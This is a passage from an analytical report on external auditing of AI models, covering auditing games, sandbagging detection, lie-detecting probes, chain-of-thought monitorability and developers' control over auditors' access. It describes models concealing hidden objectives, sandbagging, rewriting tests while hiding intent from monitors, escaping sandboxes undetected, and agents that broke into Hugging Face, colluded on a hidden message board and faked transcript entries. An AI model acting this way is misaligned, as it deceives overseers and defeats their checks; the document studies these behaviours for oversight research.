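The planted objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in reinforcement learning. Marks and his colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases. It also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired the general aim and not just a set of habits. Finally,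 they trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only black-box API access failed to find it.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show which made the difference. The data probably contributed much of the advantage, because the model had learned its objective from documents that openly described it, and a team could discover most of the answer by searching for the right words. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had AI agents play the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and found that searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning.

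Even the interpretability work depended on the data. The original teams could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept, and Anthropic had trained it on the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf autoencoder on their rebuilt model and found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited a bias. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers had no auditors to test this clue on and don't know whether it would have led anyone to the objective.

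The black-box team failed, but black-box methods might still have worked. When the researchers had the original model continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something relevant. When they had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the messages did. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model after it was trained in concealment, so auditors can't rely on them.

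A cleaner experiment would give one team only the weights and another only the data. For now, the game's results support giving auditors both. Searching the data is likely to be most useful when a fault comes from text that describes it. It would be less useful for faults that a model learns from rewards during reinforcement learning, because there may be no document to find. Auditors of open-weight models usually have to work without the data, since most developers who publish weights keep their training data private.

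### Later games

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Some would do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the others were decoys with odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

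The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, so it judged only one of the five models correctly. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes did detect one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the decoys' odd habits, and the blue team didn't know when to trust them.

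In a second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagger. This helped the team find the sandbagger it had missed, but some harmless models improved too. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half.

These scores come from only a few models and a single blue team, so they are weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general. The difference between removing sandbagging and detecting it is more useful. A tester who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding anything, as long as the tester can briefly train it on the task. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions in its summary that such training may not work for open-ended tasks, where a correct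 example is hard to write, and that outside testers don't always have permission to train the model.

A much larger experiment produced the opposite ranking of tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or a bias against AI regulation. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

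| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri tests | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus a helper model that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat plus a helper model that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus a helper model that has the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

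The three best tools are all black-box, but they need more than a normal chat window because the auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply or remove the chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from descriptive documents and had only the weaker training in concealment. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent perform slightly worse. No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger concealment training.

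The agent's limited skill explains part of this. A sparse autoencoder sometimes produced a clear clue, such as a feature for the format of programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent still asked generic questions. A better investigator might have followed the clue. The benchmark measures what one fairly small model can do with each tool, so white-box access may well become more valuable as auditing agents improve. The result is also somewhat encouraging for outsiders with only black-box access, because a developer would have helped this agent more by allowing a few extra ways of prompting than by handing over activations.

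### Exchanging access for data and computing power

Auditors who can't get more access to a model might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training probes for three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's access to the model, the number of queries used to train it and its size.

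For two of the audits, they measure success with a score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives every reply a suspicion score *s*. If the aim is to catch lies, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = *P*(*s*_lie > *s*_honest) + ½ *P*(*s*_lie = *s*_honest).

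A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

One audit tried to detect whether a developer had answered an auditor's query by secretly reporting the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changed but looked plausible. The audit used 1,500 small classifiers. When the probe received only the classifier's final prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The internals were therefore essential here, but even with all of them the average AUROC was only about 0.69.

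The pattern was different for lie detection. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and the probe had to detect the lies without seeing that instruction. Average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers. With access to a single hidden layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

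Almost all of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, though one model, Mistral, kept improving. A developer unwilling to give access to a whole model could therefore give auditors most of what they need for this task by sharing that layer's activations.

These figures are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user mentions a harmful purpose. For one kind, it was close to chance. Training on more transcripts usually lowered AUROC slightly on these other kinds, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to one type of lie. Real auditors don't know in advance how a model might lie, so the lower figure better indicates what they could expect.

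Even with a score of 0.98, most of a detector's flags would be wrong if lies were rare. Such a detector might catch 93% of lies while wrongly flagging 7% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would flag 93 lies and 6,993 honest replies, so only about one flag in 76 would be right. An auditor could use it to decide which transcripts to read, but not to accuse a model or its developer.

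For the third audit, fairness, access to the internals barely mattered. The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

In tests on 1,650 small classifiers, a larger probe reduced the error in estimating this gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries had a similar effect when the probe was large enough, but access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

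Casper and colleagues criticised Google for telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The fairness results support testing outputs in some audits, but the manipulation results show that an auditor who sees only predictions can't tell whether they are genuine. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers, so the exact numbers shouldn't be carried over to Claude or Gemini. But a law that requires only "white-box access" may give some auditors more access than they need and leave others without enough queries or computing power.

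### Levels of assurance

The depth of access also limits what an auditor can honestly tell the public. Brundage and colleagues account for this in their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which apply to a whole company as well as its models. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could detect | What could escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; black-box access to several versions, output scores, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
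| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, sample logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; failure to follow stated policy | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
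| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including on hardware; surprise inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor trusts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one the public uses. AAL-3 would suit people who think the company might cut corners, and AAL-4 is for people who assume it will cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

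In January 2026, only AAL-1 was clearly feasible, and companies had already taken part in early pilots. Brundage and colleagues, writing that month, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting confidential information. AAL-2 depends more on a company's willingness than on new technology, so it is feasible today for a company that wants it.

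They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but were very uncertain about both. Those dates look optimistic, because AAL-3 requires cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models, and researchers have tested such schemes only on small models. For the next few years, outsiders will probably be able to catch mistakes and carelessness much more reliably than deliberate deception.

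### Developers' reasons for limiting access

The most serious objection to deeper access is that someone could steal the model. A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards, and a rival could save the cost of building its own. But auditors can use white-box methods without holding a copy. In an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors send their analysis to the developer's servers and receive only the results. They could first develop the analysis on a mock model that they can access fully.

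The results of an inspection can themselves reveal confidential details of a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. Someone therefore has to vet auditors' requests. If the developer does this alone, it could refuse any inconvenient request on security grounds, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes.

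Auditors who need more freedom can work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, where a leak could be at least as dangerous as one from an AI developer. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps the model hidden from the auditor and the tests hidden from the developer. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that weren't in public use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also describes sandboxed environments and encrypted interfaces for the same purpose.

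Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor who has read a training recipe can't forget it. Companies in other industries use non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that employees are a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies constantly hire from one another. That comparison is fair for a single auditor, but a firm that audits several rivals could unintentionally pass know-how between them. The risk to trade secrets is much greater with training data and methods than with activations, which suggests that developers could share a good deal about a model's internals before trade secrets became a serious problem.

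Privacy mainly limits the sharing of training data and user logs, which may contain personal information. A developer can remove names from the records, let auditors run approved searches without reading the records, or have an AI system summarise the records. With each method, the auditor relies on a filter that the developer probably controls.

Deeper access could also endanger the public. Evaluators often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators' reports may also contain working jailbreaks. These risks are a good reason to screen auditors and limit their number, but not to deny access to a government institute that already handles such material.

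Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these risks with existing safeguards. This is convincing for output probabilities, supervised fine-tuning and a limited set of activations, but less so for complete training data. The safeguards also take staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

Most of these arrangements guard better against a dishonest auditor than against a dishonest developer. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company could connect the auditor to a safer version than the one it sells. Goyal and colleagues' manipulation experiment suggests that a trick like this would be hard to detect from the model's answers alone. Proofs like those of Liang and colleagues could rule it out, but only if someone also checked that the public is using the same weights.

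## How a developer's training choices limit what others can inspect

An auditor with complete access to a model may still learn little from it, because some inspection tools work only if the developer trained the model in a suitable way. The main example is reading the model's chain of thought. Developers can reduce a model's monitorability (how well someone reading its reasoning or actions can predict or detect misbehaviour) by how they train it, even if they withhold nothing from auditors. They sometimes do this unintentionally.

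### Why the reasoning is informative

When a developer trains a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on the final answer. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning leads to good answers, and because the model learned from human text, that reasoning is mostly in ordinary language. If no reward depends on the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls reading the chain of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works in new situations.

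In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, released in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested chain-of-thought monitoring at OpenAI. During training, the company's then most capable model found two ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating. It caught 60% of these two hacks when it saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. With the chain of thought, 77% of its flags matched one of the two hacks, compared with 81% without it, so the higher catch rate didn't come from flagging everything.

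### Penalising bad thoughts

A developer might want to penalise a model whenever a monitor spots that it intends to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. The model had to repair code until every test passed, and it could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests, and the other for passing them without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

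The version without the penalty cheated more and more as training went on, but it wrote its plans openly and the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. The penalised version cheated less and found more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model's reasoning read like ordinary debugging, but the model then rewrote a test to make it pass.

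Early in training, the penalty clearly helped. To see when this changed, the team had each version generate up to 32 solutions to a problem and accepted the first that passed the monitor. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly for the penalised version but stayed low for the other. The team could see this only because it had a separate way to detect cheating. Developers working on more varied tasks usually don't have one, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

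An outside auditor who had both models and all of their reasoning, but no information about their training, would probably judge the penalised model much safer than it was.

The hacks in the experiment were simple, and a monitor that could also see the edits to the tests would probably have caught many of them. A model may have difficulty carrying out more complicated misbehaviour without writing down some of its plan. But developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to interfere with the model's reasoning. A company that shows it to customers will want it to follow the same content rules as the answers, and a company that wants cheaper answers will want it shorter. Some developers of open-weight models have trained the chain of thought directly against a reward model, so an auditor who has the weights can face the same problem.

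### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning useful to a monitor, such as some capability or a lower cost per answer. It is one kind of alignment tax.

Measuring the tax requires a score for monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiply two rates:

monitorability = (share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent behaviour that it leaves unflagged).

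A team at OpenAI used 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behavior, including harmless ones such as which theorem the model had used to solve a problem. The monitor's score is its accuracy on cases with the property multiplied by its accuracy on cases without it. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both scores 0.81, one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability overall in the two large training runs the team examined.

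OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that a larger model does more calculation for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations, where a reader of the text can't see it. The researchers trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of capability. The most practical result was that a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could often run a smaller one that reasoned for longer. This made the reasoning much easier to monitor, but it used more computing power and could slightly reduce capability.

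As a hypothetical example of the trade between model size and reasoning length, suppose a model with 400 billion weights writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per task, and a model with 100 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens to do about as well. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller model needs about twice as much computation per task: (100 × 8,000) ÷ (400 × 1,000) = 2.

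| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Relative running cost | 1 | 2 |
| Misbehaviour flagged | 50% | 80% |
| Innocent behaviour left unflagged | 95% | 95% |
| Monitorability | 0.475 | 0.76 |

The developer pays the extra cost, and its customers may have to wait longer for answers. Much of the benefit goes to people an undetected fault would harm, so a developer may decline to pay this alignment tax for the same reasons as any other. The measurements of this trade-off are somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model in the series only once and one model didn't fit the trend.

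### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, the evidence for monitoring models' chains of thought still looked fairly good. OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote there, even when instructed to, and that they got worse with more post-training. This suggested that they would also struggle to keep incriminating plans out.

By September, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, so monitors probably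 still have a good chance of catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning.

Pachocki gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing any reasoning at all.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) supports the last cause. The researchers found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the exponential of the average penalty −log *p* in pretraining. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The researchers also found that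 reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their chains of thought. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

This problem is harder to avoid than the one in the penalty experiment, because a developer can choose not to penalise bad thoughts, but lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. Some architectural changes have a similar effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Pachocki's list of causes doesn't include this design.

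The UK's AI Security Institute found similar trends in tests it ran before models' release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could at best solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

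The institute also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The results still suggest that watching actions alone won't fully make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

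Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. If *C* is the chain of thought and *Y* is the output, the quantity they want to increase is the mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

where *H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The choice of ordinary training data matters as well. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* shows that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more monitorable in its early stages,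 but that this depends heavily on having diverse data and examples of following instructions.

Bakker and Anwar's safer training method is meant to make inspection work, so inspecting Claude or GPT-6 this way would require their developers to adopt the method.

### Good scores and recognised tests

A developer can also weaken behavioural tests by training on material that resembles them, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. More generally, Pachocki says that rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. His example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. An inspector who had tested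 only for manipulation would have given them a good score.

The Astra card gives outsiders some of the information they need to interpret its scores. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker model it hadn't used to generate training data. If Astra had resisted only the familiar attacker, that would have been a sign of training to the test. OpenAI also revised the card six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that finding no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise a test.

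OpenAI counts how often a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade or monitor it, and separately how often the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. These counts cover only what the model writes, so a model that learns to write less about grading will appear to have improved even if it recognises tests as often as before. Using a tool that reads activations, Anthropic has found signs that Claude recognised a test its output never mentioned.

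Counts of misbehaviour have a similar weakness, because they depend on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In a hypothetical case, a monitor that catches 90% of a model's 100 bad acts correctly flags 90. If a later model has 45 correct flags, it might have committed 50 bad acts at the same detection rate, or 100 at a detection rate of 45%. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but detection has probably become less reliable too. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for a monitor with the full context.

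An outsider would need different facts about training to interpret each kind of good result.

| Good result | How training could produce it without making the model safer | What the outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| No bad intent in the reasoning | The model learned to leave it out | Whether any reward depended on the text of the reasoning |
| A low rate of misbehaviour on a test | The model learned the test's scenarios | Whether training included similar scenarios, and whether the developer built the test before or after training |
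| Few remarks about being tested | The model learned not to write them | Whether training discouraged such remarks or shortened the reasoning |
| Few flags from a monitor | The model learned what that monitor misses | Whether the monitor's verdicts affected training, and how much planted misbehaviour it still catches |

Outsiders can partly check whether a model has learned a public test by writing private tests that the developer has never seen. A much higher score on the public test would suggest that it has. But if the model recognises both as tests, it could do well on both and still misbehave elsewhere.

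### Whether activations avoid the problem

Defenders of inspection can reply that reading activations doesn't depend on the developer in the same way, because a model can't produce an answer without activations, even when its text leaves out its reasons. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, their activations should also contain more of that reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before AI reviewers and human responders.

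The reply is right about accidental damage. The usual commercial pressures, such as those to shorten the reasoning or make it presentable to customers, affect the text but put little pressure on the model to disguise its activations.

A developer could still make a model's activations harder to inspect, either deliberately or in a misguided attempt to improve safety. If it lowered the reward whenever a probe detected deception, training might change the activations so that the probe no longer detected it, much as the penalty produced innocent-looking text. Nanda made this objection to using interpretability in training, and the AuditBench results suggest that stronger concealment training can make white-box tools less useful.

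Activations are also harder to use than text because someone has to establish what a signal means. The British sandbagging game showed that a probe can easily react to harmless oddities. Outside parties who read activations depend much less on how the developer trained the model, but if the model is closed, they depend more on what the developer will share.

### Commitments to readable reasoning

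OpenAI has made the clearest public commitment to preserving monitorability, which it calls a core goal of its research. Pachocki writes that the company has tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning process since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI has also said it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models' alignment generalises, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

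*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This is advice from individual researchers and doesn't bind their employers. Developers who intend to preserve monitorability may also reduce it by accident. Anthropic has disclosed that it unintentionally put training pressure on the chain of thought of some Claude models.

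Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the joint paper, which also asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI did report Astra's decline, although it reflected badly on the product. This is some evidence that the company takes the commitment seriously, but outsiders have few ways to check it.

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chain of thought from customers since o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable, but also to stop rivals from training on it. This helps keep the reasoning informative, but it also prevents most outsiders from reading it. Guan and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 and 3 and the Claude 4 models out of their comparison because Google and Anthropic also restricted access, providing only summaries of the reasoning.

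OpenAI has since released most of the datasets and the code for calculating the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Anyone can use them on a model with visible reasoning, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but only the developer and testers with special access can use them on most closed models.

Even when auditors have the full reasoning, these tests measure how readable it is now and can't establish whether the developer kept its promise. Guan and colleagues deliberately broke the rule in two training runs to see whether their evaluations would detect it. In one run, they rewarded a model for making its reasoning generally uninformative, and its monitorability dropped sharply. In the other, they penalised it for mentioning three topics, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline. The researchers suspect those topics rarely came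 up in training. Still, an auditor with a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the change.

To check directly that a developer kept its promise not to score a model's reasoning during training, an auditor would need to see the code that calculates rewards and a sample of training episodes. Existing proof-of-training schemes don't cover this kind of reinforcement learning, so the auditor would have to rely on the developer's records and staff.

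Auditors could at least use published measurements to decide what to investigate. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems they can solve without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. If a new model then did far more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity predicted, outsiders would have a good reason to ask what else the developer had changed.

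## Who controls outsiders' access and what they may publish

A developer usually doesn't have to tell outsiders what it changed in training. It also decides who may examine its unreleased models, for how long, and often what they may publish. So for closed models, premise 3 (that someone other than the developer can run an inspection tool) usually holds only if the developer consents. How much this weakens the argument for inspection depends on the terms developers set and on whether any law can override them.

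### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

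| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because other test results from OpenAI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR therefore needed OpenAI's evidence to reach its conclusion. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

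METR and OpenAI informally agreed that OpenAI's review was only for confidential details, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR thinks it reasonable for a company to check for accidental leaks, but it warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI had published extracts from similar contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). These contracts require the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, which OpenAI says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything the assessor discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. An assessor who found an unreleased model dangerous could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission, or explain which terms prevented the warning. METR could freely publish the parts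 of its work that depended only on information that had since become public, but by then a warning may come too late to affect the release.

A right to block reports can mislead the public even if companies seldom use it. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a serious fault in 20. If companies block half of the unfavourable reports, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) describe a serious fault, and can't tell that the true figure is 20%. If evaluators can announce that a company blocked a report, readers know that ten are missing and can take that into account.

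### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to stay for two days but spent six there in total, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together, and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

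The team had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a message board they set up in a software repository. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. The agents also developed a way to fake entries in their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained small fakes. No outsider could have established these findings through a public interface.

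OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven agreed questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. These limits excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could reconstruct what it had done but could not test when it would do the same again. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the break-in, so no outsider checked whether OpenAI's fixes were adequate.

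OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the start of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

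An AI company may influence an outside evaluator's report without requesting changes, because it can decline to invite the evaluator again. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its staff worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report, although METR stands by its conclusions.

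### The British institute and Mythos 5.1

Government testers can lose access too. Leading developers have let the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release, but only voluntarily. On September 9, 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The model was Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations.

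Two weeks later, Politico reported a likely reason. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request. Anthropic declined to comment, but had already said it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

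Even a willing developer may be unable to give outsiders access. Stan cites Bloomberg reporting that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government could override the company's wishes, but it used that power to restrict outsiders' access.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on October 12 that the institute would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute has since published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it regained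 access to at least one Claude model. It is the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading models, yet for several weeks its access depended on negotiations with another government.

### Promises of employee-like access

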